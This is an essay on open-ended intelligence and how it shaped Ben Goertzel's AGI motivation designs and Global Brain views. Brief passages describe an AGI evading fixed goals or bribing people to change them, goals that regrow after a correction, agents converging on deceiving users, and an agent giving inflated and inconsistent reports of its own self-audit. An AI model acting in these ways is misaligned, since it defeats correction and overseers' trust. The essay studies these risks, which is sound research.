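# The influence of Weinbaum and Veitas's open-ended intelligence on Ben Goertzel's AGI thinking

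## What is open-ended intelligence?

Open-ended intelligence is a theory of what intelligence is and where it comes from. In this theory, intelligence is the process through which agents, their surroundings and their goals form in the first place. Intelligence is more usually understood as an agent's skill at reaching its goals, so that an agent is more intelligent the more reliably it reaches them and the more kinds of situation it can do so in. In the open-ended theory, that skill is one of the things the process produces.

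In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Ben Goertzel describes open-ended intelligence roughly as a system's ability to keep itself in existence while turning into something beyond its current reality. The idea comes from David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, a philosopher of complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Viktoras Veitas, who worked with him there at the Global Brain Institute and later wrote a thesis on the idea's computing side. Goertzel, who adopted the idea, is an AI researcher. He leads SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services, and OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source software framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning machines that can do any intellectual task a human can).

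*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) is the main statement of the theory. A short version appeared in the 2016 AGI conference proceedings, which Goertzel co-edited, and the full paper came out in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. The theory builds on an earlier paper, *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, in which Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) argued that researchers who want to understand general intelligence should study how a mind grows its abilities, and generalise from children to any developing system.

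### The goal-based definition and what it takes for granted

Weinbaum and Veitas criticize a definition of intelligence by the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered about seventy definitions and summarized their common features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they expressed this definition mathematically. At each turn, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

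One of their examples is a coin game. Two coins go up, the player guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and switches. For an overall score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's expected reward over every computable environment and give the simpler ones more weight:

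Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over environments μ, V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Goertzel's earlier wording, "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", emphasizes the real world more, but Weinbaum and Veitas consider it essentially the same definition.

They find that this picture leaves four things unexplained. The first is an agent with a clear boundary, which settles in advance what can pass between it and everything else. The second is an environment with a fixed character, which the agent can learn about and respond to but cannot remake. The third is a goal, which ranks some states of the world above others and so turns them into rewards. The fourth is the set of capacities the agent has from the start, such as a memory and the computing power to match actions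 to observations. In the coin game, the player exists, wants coins and can count before the first toss. That is a sensible starting point for writing a program to play the game. But they object that a definition of intelligence that starts there leaves out how any of these things came about, when working out what the problem is may already take intelligence.

Weinbaum and Veitas reject the possible defense of making the goal as general as the environments. They consider a "universal goal" absurd because it would have to contain conflicting aims, so any sequence of actions that served some of them would damage others. They argue that having any goal means breaking a symmetry and taking up one perspective out of many.

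That seems right, but Legg and Hutter never needed a universal goal. Each environment in their sum has its own reward, so the agent pursues coins in one and checkmate in another, never every goal at once. Weinbaum and Veitas also overstate their case when they say the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals emerge during the interaction. An environment in the formalism is a probability rule that takes the whole history into account, including the agent's own moves, so it can contain any partner or opponent whose behaviour a computer could simulate, even one whose aims shift in response to what the agent does. Their objection does hold in a narrower form, because the reward is fixed before scoring starts and the formalism therefore cannot express the agent under test acquiring its *own* goal along the way.

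### Individuation

Weinbaum and Veitas draw their account of the earlier stage from Gilbert Simondon, a twentieth-century French philosopher who mainly studied individuation, the process by which an individual comes to be. An individual here is anything we can pick out as one thing, such as a crystal, an animal or an institution. They say that philosophers since Aristotle have started from finished things with stable properties and explained new things by pointing to other finished things. For instance, a theory of how planets form begins with a star and a set of fixed conditions. Simondon instead starts from the process of individuation and treats the finished thing as a pause in that process.

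The example in the 2015 paper is two people having an argument. As long as they keep arguing without agreeing, the situation is metastable, meaning that it holds together for now but could tip. One of them may suddenly see the other's point, or they may find that they disagree more than either thought, and the exchange may become heated or even violent, at which point it is no longer an argument. A tension drives the exchange, since each wants to hold on to a view and change the other's. This tension exists because their views are incompatible while the situation calls for them to act together. Each point they settle becomes a structure that belongs to the pair and shapes what they can say to each other next. The unsettled points, which Simondon calls the preindividual, stay inside the relationship and may later extend the agreement or wreck it. In harder cases, the parties do not share a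 language and have to work out whether a strong hug is friendly or a threat.

Individuation resembles self-organisation, in which order can arise without anyone imposing it, but Weinbaum and Veitas distinguish the two. In the usual models of self-organisation, a system moves like a ball over a pre-existing landscape of hills and valleys until it settles in a valley. In individuation, the movement can reshape the landscape and even change the number of variables needed to describe it.

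The mechanism is called transduction. They write it as a chain in which structures (S) and operations (O) alternate:

S1 → O1 → S2 → O2 → S3 → …

Each structure limits which operations can come next, and each operation turns the structure into one of a limited number of new ones. In their 2014 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas quote Simondon's example of a crystal growing from a seed in a saturated liquid, where each layer of molecules serves as the template for the next. A program that rewrites its own code as it runs is perhaps a closer match, because its operations change the rules for later operations. The early steps can be quite random. If certain structures and operations begin to recur and stabilize each other, an individual has formed, though it may still fall apart.

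They add that nobody can work out the result in advance, by deduction or by generalising from earlier cases, because every incompatibility is unique. Their own examples are evidence against this. Table salt always crystallises in cubes, and embryos of one species develop along much the same path. In 2014 they had attributed the regular stages of childhood to steady influences from parents, society and genes. This suggests that transduction can be predictable or unpredictable, depending on the surroundings.

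### Making sense before there is anyone to make it

The theory so far describes how anything forms, including a galaxy. Intelligence comes in with sense-making, by which Weinbaum and Veitas mean bringing forth distinctions, objects and relations from an unformed situation. Sense-making normally requires a subject, but they need it to occur before any subject exists. They address this through an old philosophical puzzle. David Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience, but experience seems to need a subject who has it. Immanuel Kant posited a subject that already has categories such as space and time, but this leaves the origin of those categories unexplained. They argue that the goal-based definition follows Kant, since its agent has capacities and goals before it has observed anything. They side with Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher who drew on Simondon and proposed to assume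 neither subject nor object and to ask how both could emerge from a field that contains neither.

The closest scientific idea to open-ended intelligence is enactivism, a school of cognitive science which holds that an organism brings forth its world by acting in it. Enactivists tie sense-making to self-preservation, so that things matter to an organism according to how they affect its continued identity. Weinbaum and Veitas separate the two. In their account, before an individual has formed there is "still no one for whom sense is being made", and the process has no built-in preference for keeping anything intact.

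Weinbaum and Veitas's model of open-ended intelligence starts with a large population of simple parts that affect each other. By chance, some parts affect each other more than they affect the rest, which creates the first hint of a boundary. If parts that already interact tend to interact more, the boundary becomes firmer. This happens among neurons when the connections between cells that fire together grow stronger. It also happens in a crowd whose members speak several languages, as people drift towards those they can understand and form language groups without anyone deciding where the groups will be.

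The patch becomes an individual in a stronger sense when it reaches operational closure, a condition Weinbaum and Veitas take from the enactivists. Every process in the network then depends on other processes in it and helps to keep others going, as in a living cell. A closed network maintains an identity and tends to resist change, so individuation would seem to end there. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore loosen the condition. There must always, or nearly always, be some closure, but its members can change gradually, with most of them shared from one step to the next. After enough steps, the thing may be radically different. They call this a fluid identity. An everyday example would be a football club that changes its players, ground and owners over a century. They think most real things are like this, and that intelligence grows where coordinated and chance interactions are roughly in balance.

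The same process repeats at every scale. Cells form organisms and organisms form societies, with each level providing the raw material for the next and, in principle, no top level. Weinbaum and Veitas object to definitions that start from ready-made agents, but their own model starts from a population of agents with properties and capacities. They call this a simplification in a footnote, because the parts are never completely formed either, and in 2014 they had called such descriptions "scaffolding". But this qualification only moves the assumption down a level, where the same problem recurs. The model explains how new agents form out of simpler ones, but not how agents form in a field that has none, which their appeal to Deleuze was supposed to explain.

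### Where values come from

Weinbaum and Veitas treat goals the same way. Legg and Hutter's agent has a reward signal from the start. Enactivists let an organism generate its own particular values, but they assume one value beneath them all, the survival of its identity. Weinbaum and Veitas assume no such underlying value. Their example is the price of a good in a big market. Several vendors sell it and buyers haggle with each of them separately, so the price varies between vendors. As information spreads, the differences shrink and a going rate emerges that nobody set. In their account, other values form in a similar way. They begin as "proto-values", which are incoherent or in conflict, and settle as the system itself forms. The system then regulates these values as a body regulates its temperature, and its identity is just a set of such quantities kept within bounds.

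Evolution shows this better than the market does, and Weinbaum and Veitas rely on it heavily. In a market, buyers and sellers arrive already wanting goods and money, and haggling turns those private wants into a shared price without explaining them. Evolution produced eyes and wings as solutions to problems that nobody had posed and that an observer can state only after looking at the solutions. They argue that evolution deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does.

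### The proposed measure

They also try to put a number on all this, or at least to say what the number would depend on:

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

Int_t(P) is the open-ended intelligence in a population P at time t. I is integration, the degree to which the agents' states depend on each other. OC is operational complexity, which should reflect how many distinct behaviours the population has as a whole. On this view, coordination lies somewhere between agents ignoring each other, which does not make a system, and agents all doing the same thing, which makes a redundant one.

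Both quantities rest on entropy, H, the average number of bits it takes to report a state (one bit for a fair coin). Integration is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole population:

I(P) = Σ H(p_i) − H(P)

Operational complexity uses mutual information, MI(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), which is how many bits one part reveals about another. Split the population into a group of k agents and everyone else, and take the mutual information between the two sides. Average this over all groups of size k, then add up the averages for k from 1 to half the population:

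OC(P) = Σ ⟨MI(X^k, P − X^k)⟩

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each show 0 or 1 with equal chance (the numbers are not Weinbaum and Veitas's). With three agents, k can only be 1, so OC is the average information that one agent shares with the other two.

| Illustration: three binary agents | H(P), bits | I(P), bits | OC(P), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical | 1 | 2 | 1 |
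| Partly coordinated (C shows 1 only when A and B differ) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Weinbaum and Veitas write that a collection of unrelated agents has the *highest* operational complexity, but their formula gives it zero, as the top row shows. Their description sounds more like the joint entropy H(P), which does peak when the agents are independent. But H(P) would be useless here as a second measure alongside I, since it is just 3 minus I. Neuroscientists call the formula neural complexity, and according to *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics of the human connectome* it tends to be low both for independent parts and for highly dependent ones. The formula therefore suits their purpose better than their description does, though it takes more than three agents to show this. With four agents, two pairs of twins score about 2.33 bits and four copies score 2.

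The bigger gap is that Weinbaum and Veitas never specify the function F, so the formula can't rank actual systems. The choice of F matters, because if it simply rises with both ingredients, the three identical agents (2 and 1) score higher than the partly coordinated ones (1 and 1), and the formula favors redundancy. They ask for a "balanced combination" but don't specify it further. They acknowledge that this work is preliminary, that it is unclear whether anyone can quantify individuation in general, and that the statistics of signals leave out what the signals mean to the agents, which matters a good deal when the agents are people.

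A cluster index in the same appendix is more usable. It divides the integration inside a group by the information the group shares with everything outside it, and a value far above 1 marks a distinct cluster. The index could find boundaries in real data, though it would not measure the intelligence of anything inside them.

The goal-based score is also hard to use. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and no program can compute K in general. But every term in the score is defined, so it orders agents in principle and researchers can try to approximate it. They can't do the same for Int_t(P), because F is undefined.

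### A rival definition, or a different subject?

Weinbaum and Veitas usually present their concept as complementary to the established one, not as a refutation of it. They say that they do not depart radically from the idea of intelligence as problem-solving, since an individual is a kind of solution whose problem becomes visible afterwards. Elsewhere they make stronger claims, announcing a paradigm shift and calling their kind of intelligence "truly general" and the goal-directed kind limited. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, Veitas (2019) describes open-ended intelligence as the process from which goal-directed intelligence emerges, and also treats optimisation as a special case of a broader process. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a process can produce something of a different kind from itself. For example, the fact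 that evolution produced intelligent animals does not show that evolution is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter had already considered agents with no objective. They wrote that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Evolution is a fair answer to the charge of being unobservable, because its products are everywhere. Weinbaum and Veitas partly concede the charge of having no practical consequence, admitting that what open-ended intelligence produces looks inherently unpredictable and therefore hard to use.

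Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a helpful way of handling such disputes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When an exact concept replaces a vague everyday word, Carnap judges the replacement as more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong, by its closeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The goal-based definition is much more exact than Weinbaum and Veitas's. It is also closer to ordinary use, because Weinbaum and Veitas find limited traces of intelligence in rivers, buildings and wars. It takes longer to judge which definition is more fruitful.

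Carnap also noticed that people who quarrelled over the meaning of "probability" were often talking about two different things, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. This observation fits the present case better than the tests do. Legg and Hutter define how good an agent is at achieving its goals, while Weinbaum and Veitas describe how agents with goals come to exist. A complete answer to either question would leave the other open. The critique does succeed against the word "general", because a score that takes the reward as given cannot measure an agent's ability to form its own goals, however many environments it covers.

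## How did the idea change Goertzel's account of intelligence and his AGI designs?

Goertzel started with his own goal-based definition of general intelligence, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He gave this definition in his 1991 book *The Structure of Intelligence* and used algorithmic information theory to make "complex" precise. Legg and Hutter's later formula takes its shortest-program measure from the same theory. On Goertzel's definition, narrow AI differs from general AI by degree. A checkers program can beat most people, but it has one simple goal and plays on a board that people have set up for it.

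*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes a talk in which Goertzel says that Weaver's work made him reconsider his "previous fixation on achieving complex goals in complex environments". Weaver's picture of goals that form and dissolve appealed to him partly because it matched his own experience, since he often sets himself goals and then redefines or abandons them. He also stopped thinking that the field needs a crisp definition of general intelligence, which he now regards as many-sided and somewhat hazy.

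Goertzel kept his earlier definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He and his colleagues intend Hyperon to meet this definition and also to be an open-ended intelligence. Its goals include ones the system states explicitly and ones that arise from its self-organisation.

These two aims can conflict. A system judged by whether it reaches a goal should usually stick with that goal, while an open-ended system may drop it halfway. Counting implicit goals reduces the conflict, but it also makes the first standard much easier to meet. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel says that an observer can often identify in hindsight what such a system was pursuing, but generally can't predict what it will pursue after it has transformed itself. An observer who picks the goal afterwards will nearly always find one the system achieved, so only explicit goals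 provide a real test.

The Hyperon talk mentions Weaver's 2018 thesis, but Goertzel had already discussed the idea in a 2015 essay on superintelligence that names both Weinbaum and Veitas. *Open-Ended Motivations*, his first detailed attempt to turn the idea into a motivational system, dates from August 2021, when he linked to it as "posted just now" in a mailing-list thread (Goertzel, 2021, *AGI discussion group, Aug 13 7:30AM Pacific*). *Open-Ended Motivations* credits Weaver's thesis. The Hyperon paper credits Weaver in the text but cites the joint paper with Veitas, and Goertzel's 2024 paper on metagoals cites Weinbaum alone. Goertzel's work gradually stops crediting Veitas, though Veitas co-wrote the theory's main statement and deserves equal credit for it.

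### Individuation becomes self-preservation

Goertzel also changed the meaning of "individuation". For Weinbaum and Veitas, it is the process by which an individual forms, with no built-in tendency to keep that individual intact. For Goertzel, it is essentially the individual's survival under uncertain conditions with limited resources. He pairs it with a second drive, self-transcendence, a system's growth into forms that its earlier versions could not have understood. He likens the two to Hegel's Being and Becoming. The two drives conflict, because stability limits how a system can change, and after radical change its survival is no longer guaranteed.

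Goertzel derives self-transcendence from transduction, the chain of structures and operations in Weinbaum and Veitas's theory. In their theory, transduction is how individuation happens, so Goertzel has split one process in two. He calls whatever holds a system together "individuation" and whatever transforms it "self-transcendence."

The result still resembles Weinbaum and Veitas's fluid identity, in which a network always keeps some closure while its members gradually change. Goertzel departs from them more on values. They had refused to follow the enactivists in making survival the basic value, and he restores it as one of two basic drives. In 2021 he warned readers that the definition was in his wording and not Weaver's. In the 2023 talk he presents both drives as Weaver's view, so someone who meets open-ended intelligence through Hyperon will learn Goertzel's version.

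He also sketches a way to assess this kind of intelligence. An observer picks out a system S(1), then a later system S(2) that counts as its continuation, then S(3), and so on. The more complex the chain's environment and its interactions with that environment, the more intelligent the chain is. Goal-seeking becomes a special case, in which the observer favours chains that do well on some simple function, such as total reward.

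Goertzel reasons that a chain has to be complex and intelligent to keep going amid so much complexity. This seems doubtful, because gut bacteria have kept going for millions of years inside some of the most complex environments on Earth, and few people would call a bacterium a general intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that the intelligence belongs to evolution, but then the score would no longer help anyone assess a particular machine.

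### Two goals and a contradiction

Goertzel asks what should sit at the top of an open-ended system's motivations. He considers the answer "nothing", with motives simply forming and dissolving as the system runs, which would be closest to Weinbaum and Veitas. He thinks there is more to it, and proposes two goals:

- G0: maintain individuation, and self-transcend.
- G1: enable G0 for all systems.

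G0 requires a system to stay itself and become something else. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner that accepted one could justify any action. Paraconsistent logic blocks that inference and lets a statement be true, false, both or neither. Goertzel's example is "Future me is the same as past me", which he would mark as both true and false for anyone who is really growing.

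Goertzel prefers this logic for a practical reason. Most learning agents choose actions by expected reward, which averages the good and bad outcomes. An action that is equally likely to gain or lose ten points therefore has an expected reward of zero, the same as doing nothing. Goertzel would have the system keep the good and bad outcomes separate, because thinking about both may show that the system has defined the action or the reward badly.

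OpenCog already represents motivation with rules of the form "this context and this procedure imply this goal". Probabilistic Logic Networks, its reasoning system, attaches a degree of certainty to each rule. Goertzel proposes reading the "and" and the "implies" paraconsistently. The existing truth values convert directly, so the main work would be deciding which inferences the system should make first.

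An agent that has recorded a conflict still has to decide how to act. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel tries to address this by adding a second pair of motives, acceptance and compassion, and crossing it with the first to get four perspectives on any situation. The system favours actions on which the perspectives reinforce each other, an effect he calls resonance. In one of his scenarios, an AGI advises David, whose husband is about to undergo radical cognitive enhancement. Almost nobody who undergoes enhancement regrets it, but David can't tell from his present position whether that should reassure him. Goertzel admits that a real dilemma may have no option with high resonance, so the method can describe David's problem without solving it.

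A more basic problem with G1 is that "all systems" includes smallpox, whose individuation harms ours. G1 needs a rule for which systems count and how much, but it doesn't include one.

### Metagoals

A system that rewrites itself may also rewrite its goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for a way to control this without preventing growth. A metagoal is a goal about how the system's goals may change. He considers one kind that keeps the top-level goals roughly unchanged (goal stability) and another that lets them change at a limited pace (moderated goal evolution).

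Goertzel rejects the simpler option of locking the goals in place, because the adaptable parts of a system tend to find ways around the fixed ones. An AGI could also persuade or bribe someone to change the parts it can't change itself. Having other AIs monitor it helps only if those AIs have suitable motives. He also thinks human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for an exact copy of them to be coherent.

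His alternative relies on fixed-point theorems. He describes the system as a probability distribution over its possible states, and self-modification as an operation F that turns one distribution into the next. A fixed point is a distribution that F leaves unchanged. If F is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two distributions by at least a constant factor, there is exactly one fixed point and repeated self-modification leads to it. Schauder's theorem guarantees a fixed point under different conditions but doesn't show how to find it, so Goertzel turns to constructive versions that find an approximate one. These versions suit systems with more computing power, which can modify themselves in larger steps.

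Each metagoal comes in three versions. In the first and simplest, the metagoal stays constant. In the second, it may change gradually. In the third, the standard for what counts as gradual may change too. Goertzel also suggests a hybrid, in which the system lets its goals evolve when that looks feasible and returns to keeping them stable when things are too uncertain.

The contraction theorem offers less protection than the phrase "goal stability" suggests, because a contraction approaches the same fixed point wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding three gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6 when starting from 0, and it also approaches 6 when starting from 100. Similarly, a self-modifying system could settle smoothly on goals that its makers never chose. To prevent this, they would have to ensure that the intended goals are the fixed point, which is the hard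 part. Moderated evolution has a similar weakness, since it limits how fast the goals change but not how far they eventually move.

### MetaMo and the conversational agents

Lian and Goertzel presented MetaMo, a framework for AGI motivation, at the 2025 AGI conference. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes a motivational state in MetaMo as the agent's goals combined with its modulators, settings such as arousal that affect how it pursues those goals. The agent appraises its situation and then decides what to do, and F now stands for those two steps together. Individuation and self-transcendence become overgoals, standing drives above the ordinary goals. Individuation pulls the agent towards caution and a stable identity, while self-transcendence pulls it towards exploration.

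MetaMo requires F to satisfy a looser version of the contraction condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are two possible motivational states and d is the distance between them. The states could belong to two copies of an agent, one of which has just had an upsetting conversation. Suppose c is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the copies start 1 apart. After one update they are at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6 apart. The maximum distance falls to 0.4 after the second update and 0.3 after the third, and it keeps falling towards ε/(1 − c) = 0.2.

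The condition therefore stops a disturbance from growing without limit. Small gaps can still widen, since copies that start 0.01 apart may be 0.105 apart after one update, but the limit on their gap also tends to 0.2. Meeting the condition does not show that the goals are good. If every copy of an agent settled on deceiving its users, the gap between them would be zero and the agent would pass.

This formula is also an odd condition for an open-ended system, because it compares states in a space that the designers have already defined. Weinbaum and Veitas insisted that individuation can change the number of variables needed to describe a thing. The formula captures what Goertzel means by individuation much better than what he means by self-transcendence.

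Mikeda and Goertzel adapt MetaMo to agents that mainly talk. The agent has needs such as competence, less uncertainty, affiliation and legitimacy. It tries to keep each within an acceptable band instead of maximising it, so that it doesn't keep nurturing someone indefinitely. If a student arrives in distress, the need to nurture rises sharply, and the agent might respond with empathy and then guide the student's breathing. Weinbaum and Veitas similarly compare values to body temperature, but the designers of Mikeda and Goertzel's agent choose its values in advance.

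At the end of each cycle, the agent moves part of the way from its current motivational state to a target state. The fraction it moves is

α = α₀(1 − g_Ind) + β₀ · g_Trans

where g_Ind and g_Trans are the strengths of the two overgoals and α₀ and β₀ are constants. Suppose that α₀ is 0.3 and β₀ is 0.4. An agent with strong individuation (0.9) and weak self-transcendence (0.1) moves 7% of the way, and one with 0.2 and 0.8 moves 56%. The overgoals have other jobs too, since self-transcendence also widens the agent's search for ideas and individuation tightens its standards of evidence. Still, what began as growth into forms beyond a system's understanding has become, in this equation, a step size. The paper's reference list includes neither Weinbaum nor Veitas.

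### What has been built

Most of this is still theoretical. In 2021 Goertzel described the paraconsistent reading of G0 as something to experiment with in Hyperon, and the later work on resonance is supported only by toy simulations. The metagoals paper sketches its proofs and leaves experiments for later. A notice on the Hyperon forum, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, points to code and documentation for MetaMo but gives no test results. Mikeda and Goertzel say that their work is not "a complete implemented system" and that they have not yet connected the agent's rule for scoring actions to MetaMo's contraction guarantee.

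In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes a related system that is running, an agent called Max Botnick built on a design named OmegaClaw. A large language model handles the dialogue, with a fairly thin layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning on top. Goertzel calls it "definitely not human-level AGI yet".

Max audited seven of its beliefs about itself and later reported that five were inflated and that it had noticed none of these until a colleague challenged it. This bears on the metagoals because a system that can't detect its own errors will struggle to measure how far its goals have drifted. But the episode is an anecdote, and the numbers come from the agent itself, which told Goertzel in a later message that the colleague had caught two of the seven. Max went on to write code for regular checks across its different stores of beliefs, but the code was not yet running in its main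 loop when Goertzel asked about it.

In *Goals That Grow Back*, written at the AGI conference in July 2026, Goertzel proposes a test of whether an agent possesses a goal or merely stores it. The test is to delete the explicit statement of the goal, along with some supporting memories, from a copy of the agent and see whether the goal returns and regains control of behaviour. If it does, the agent possesses the goal. The amount of damage a goal can survive is its "regenerative depth".

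This extends the metagoals to cover damage that a system suffers as well as changes that it chooses. Goertzel argues that drift stays below a fixed limit, however many changes accumulate, as long as repair between changes undoes more drift than the next change adds. Resolving the tension between keeping one's values and remaining open-ended then depends partly on how much recovery time is allowed. This repair is also the closest that his designs come to operational closure, because other processes sustain the goal by continually rebuilding it.

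Goertzel believes OmegaClaw agents can have goals in this sense, but he had not yet measured a regenerative depth when he wrote the post. A reader pointed out in a comment that the mechanism can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. A deeply rooted bad value would therefore grow back after someone tried to remove it.

### The verdict on language models

Open-endedness also shaped how Goertzel judged other people's AI. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) called the language models of that year "closed-scope", meaning that they could do a very wide range of tasks, but only kinds that already had examples on the internet. He argued that human intelligence was more open-ended, since the internet is full of things that nobody knew how to do a century ago. He concluded that gradually improving such models was not a practical route to human-level AGI, though they could be useful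 parts of a larger system.

AI systems have crossed that boundary. In November 2026, they helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer verified the proof. No such proof existed online for a model to imitate. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports the result alongside a series of other solved conjectures.

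OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has also done well in unfamiliar settings. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites its results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments where an agent must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human baseline.

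Weinbaum and Veitas's question about where goals come from is separate, because working out the goal of a puzzle is different from forming a goal of one's own. VentureBeat reports that human researchers still set the agenda in mathematics and supply the initial strategies.

Goertzel still takes a middle position on language models, as he did in 2023. His view falls somewhere between that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had called them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and that of Joelle Pineau, a former head of Meta's AI research lab, who said only that current methods would take a little longer to get there than expected. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel doubts that scaling improves a model's grasp of the real world. By September 2026, he was writing in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) that AI had come close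 enough to human-level generality to turn a few philosophers' abstract worries into a mass phenomenon.

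## How does the idea connect the Global Brain to decentralised AGI?

The Global Brain is the idea that people, computers and their networks are forming one distributed intelligent system. Francis Heylighen, a systems scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is one of its main theorists. Weinbaum and Veitas wrote about open-ended intelligence at the institute he directed, and Goertzel had been in contact with him since 1996. Goertzel later combined the Global Brain and open-ended intelligence in an argument for decentralised AGI, meaning AGI that grows out of a network no single company or government controls.

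### Heylighen's Global Brain

Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, compares the internet to a nervous system for humanity. He claims that the network as a whole solves problems, makes decisions and discovers ideas, and that nobody controls it, because its knowledge is spread over all its human and technical parts. His most impressive example is Wikipedia, where one person writes a rough article, a reader corrects a mistake, and another adds a source, all without being assigned the work. Heylighen calls this stigmergy, which means coordination through the traces that people leave in a shared medium.

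Heylighen explains how a new level of organisation could arise using the metasystem transition, an idea the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin described in 1977. In a metasystem transition, separate systems join into a larger one with a new level of control. Single cells became multicellular organisms this way, and Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, also counts the origin of life and sexual reproduction as metasystem transitions. Turchin predicted that people would eventually form a global being by connecting their nervous systems directly. Heylighen gives the web that role instead. He and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that strengthen the links people often follow in sequence, much as the brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. The algorithms eventually replace the whole sequence with one direct link. A web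 that used them would gradually learn what its users need.

The comparison with cells is limited because the cells in a body share nearly all their genes, while people compete, and some take from a group without giving anything back. Heylighen admits that humanity is not yet a superorganism, and he offers two answers to the problem of these free riders. First, someone who shares information loses almost nothing, so free riders have little to exploit in a network that exchanges knowledge. Second, people in close contact tend to adopt the majority's rules, and groups whose rules favour cooperation outcompete the rest. The first answer works for encyclopedias but not for electricity or computer chips, which an AGI network also needs. The second works only if cooperative majorities already exist somewhere and their groups outcompete others.

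PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019) dates the Global Brain Institute to 2012, with Heylighen as director. The institute belongs to CLEA, a research centre at the same university, and CLEA's *global brain and the future information society* credits a large donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation for the institute's creation. In 2012, Heylighen, Weinbaum, Veitas and two colleagues wrote a working paper towards a mathematical model of the Global Brain. They studied how "challenges", which are problems or opportunities that prompt somebody to act, travel through a network. Whoever meets a challenge does what they can and passes on the rest. For example, someone who wants a date asks a friend, who asks another friend, until the request reaches a good match.

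### What Weinbaum and Veitas changed

Much of this carries over into the 2015 paper. Weinbaum and Veitas also study large numbers of agents that coordinate without a leader, and their levels built on levels resemble Turchin's. In their account, when a new kind of individual, such as a species or the mobile phone, becomes common and varied enough, it can serve as raw material for a further level. They suggest that this may drive Turchin's metasystem transitions, but they don't develop or test the idea.

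Weinbaum and Veitas differ from Heylighen over goals. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen defines a mind as an agent that interprets what it perceives according to its values and then acts to further them. In anything that evolved, those values are rooted in survival and growth. Society also has values, such as drinkable water and education, and its intelligence consists in dealing with the challenges those values define. This is close to the goal-based definition of intelligence, because the values exist before the intelligence acts on them. In 2012 Weinbaum and Veitas helped model how challenges spread, and by 2015 they were asking how anything becomes a challenge in the first place.

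Weinbaum and Veitas also see conflict differently from Heylighen. He treats friction between people as waste and wants the network to remove it, leading to a state of peace and abundance that he likens to Eden. Weinbaum and Veitas think a system keeps developing because of incompatibility, so in their view nothing new would form in such a state.

Heylighen doesn't want uniformity either. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he answers the worry about totalitarianism by predicting that tighter integration will bring more freedom and diversity. But one of his remedies for free riding is pressure to conform, which also falls on people who disagree for good reasons. Weinbaum and Veitas's theory better explains why a network would need such people, but it offers less help with preventing free riding.

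### Goertzel's earlier decentralism

Goertzel favoured decentralisation long before he encountered open-ended intelligence. In a talk quoted by Goertzel and colleagues, he recalls posting a web page in 1995 that announced a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform. He and Heylighen came into contact in 1996 and founded the Global Brain Group. According to Heylighen, most of the active researchers in the field joined, including Turchin. So Goertzel started out separately but soon became part of the same tradition.

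In the late 1990s Goertzel worked on Webmind, a project to run large numbers of self-organising, pattern-recognising agents across the internet. His earlier experiments had produced nothing practical, and he suspected that they were too small. His 2001 book *Creating Internet Intelligence* described Webmind as part of a Global Brain. Powerful AGI systems would run on decentralised computers and serve as the Global Brain's "cognitive hub", where much of its thinking would be concentrated.

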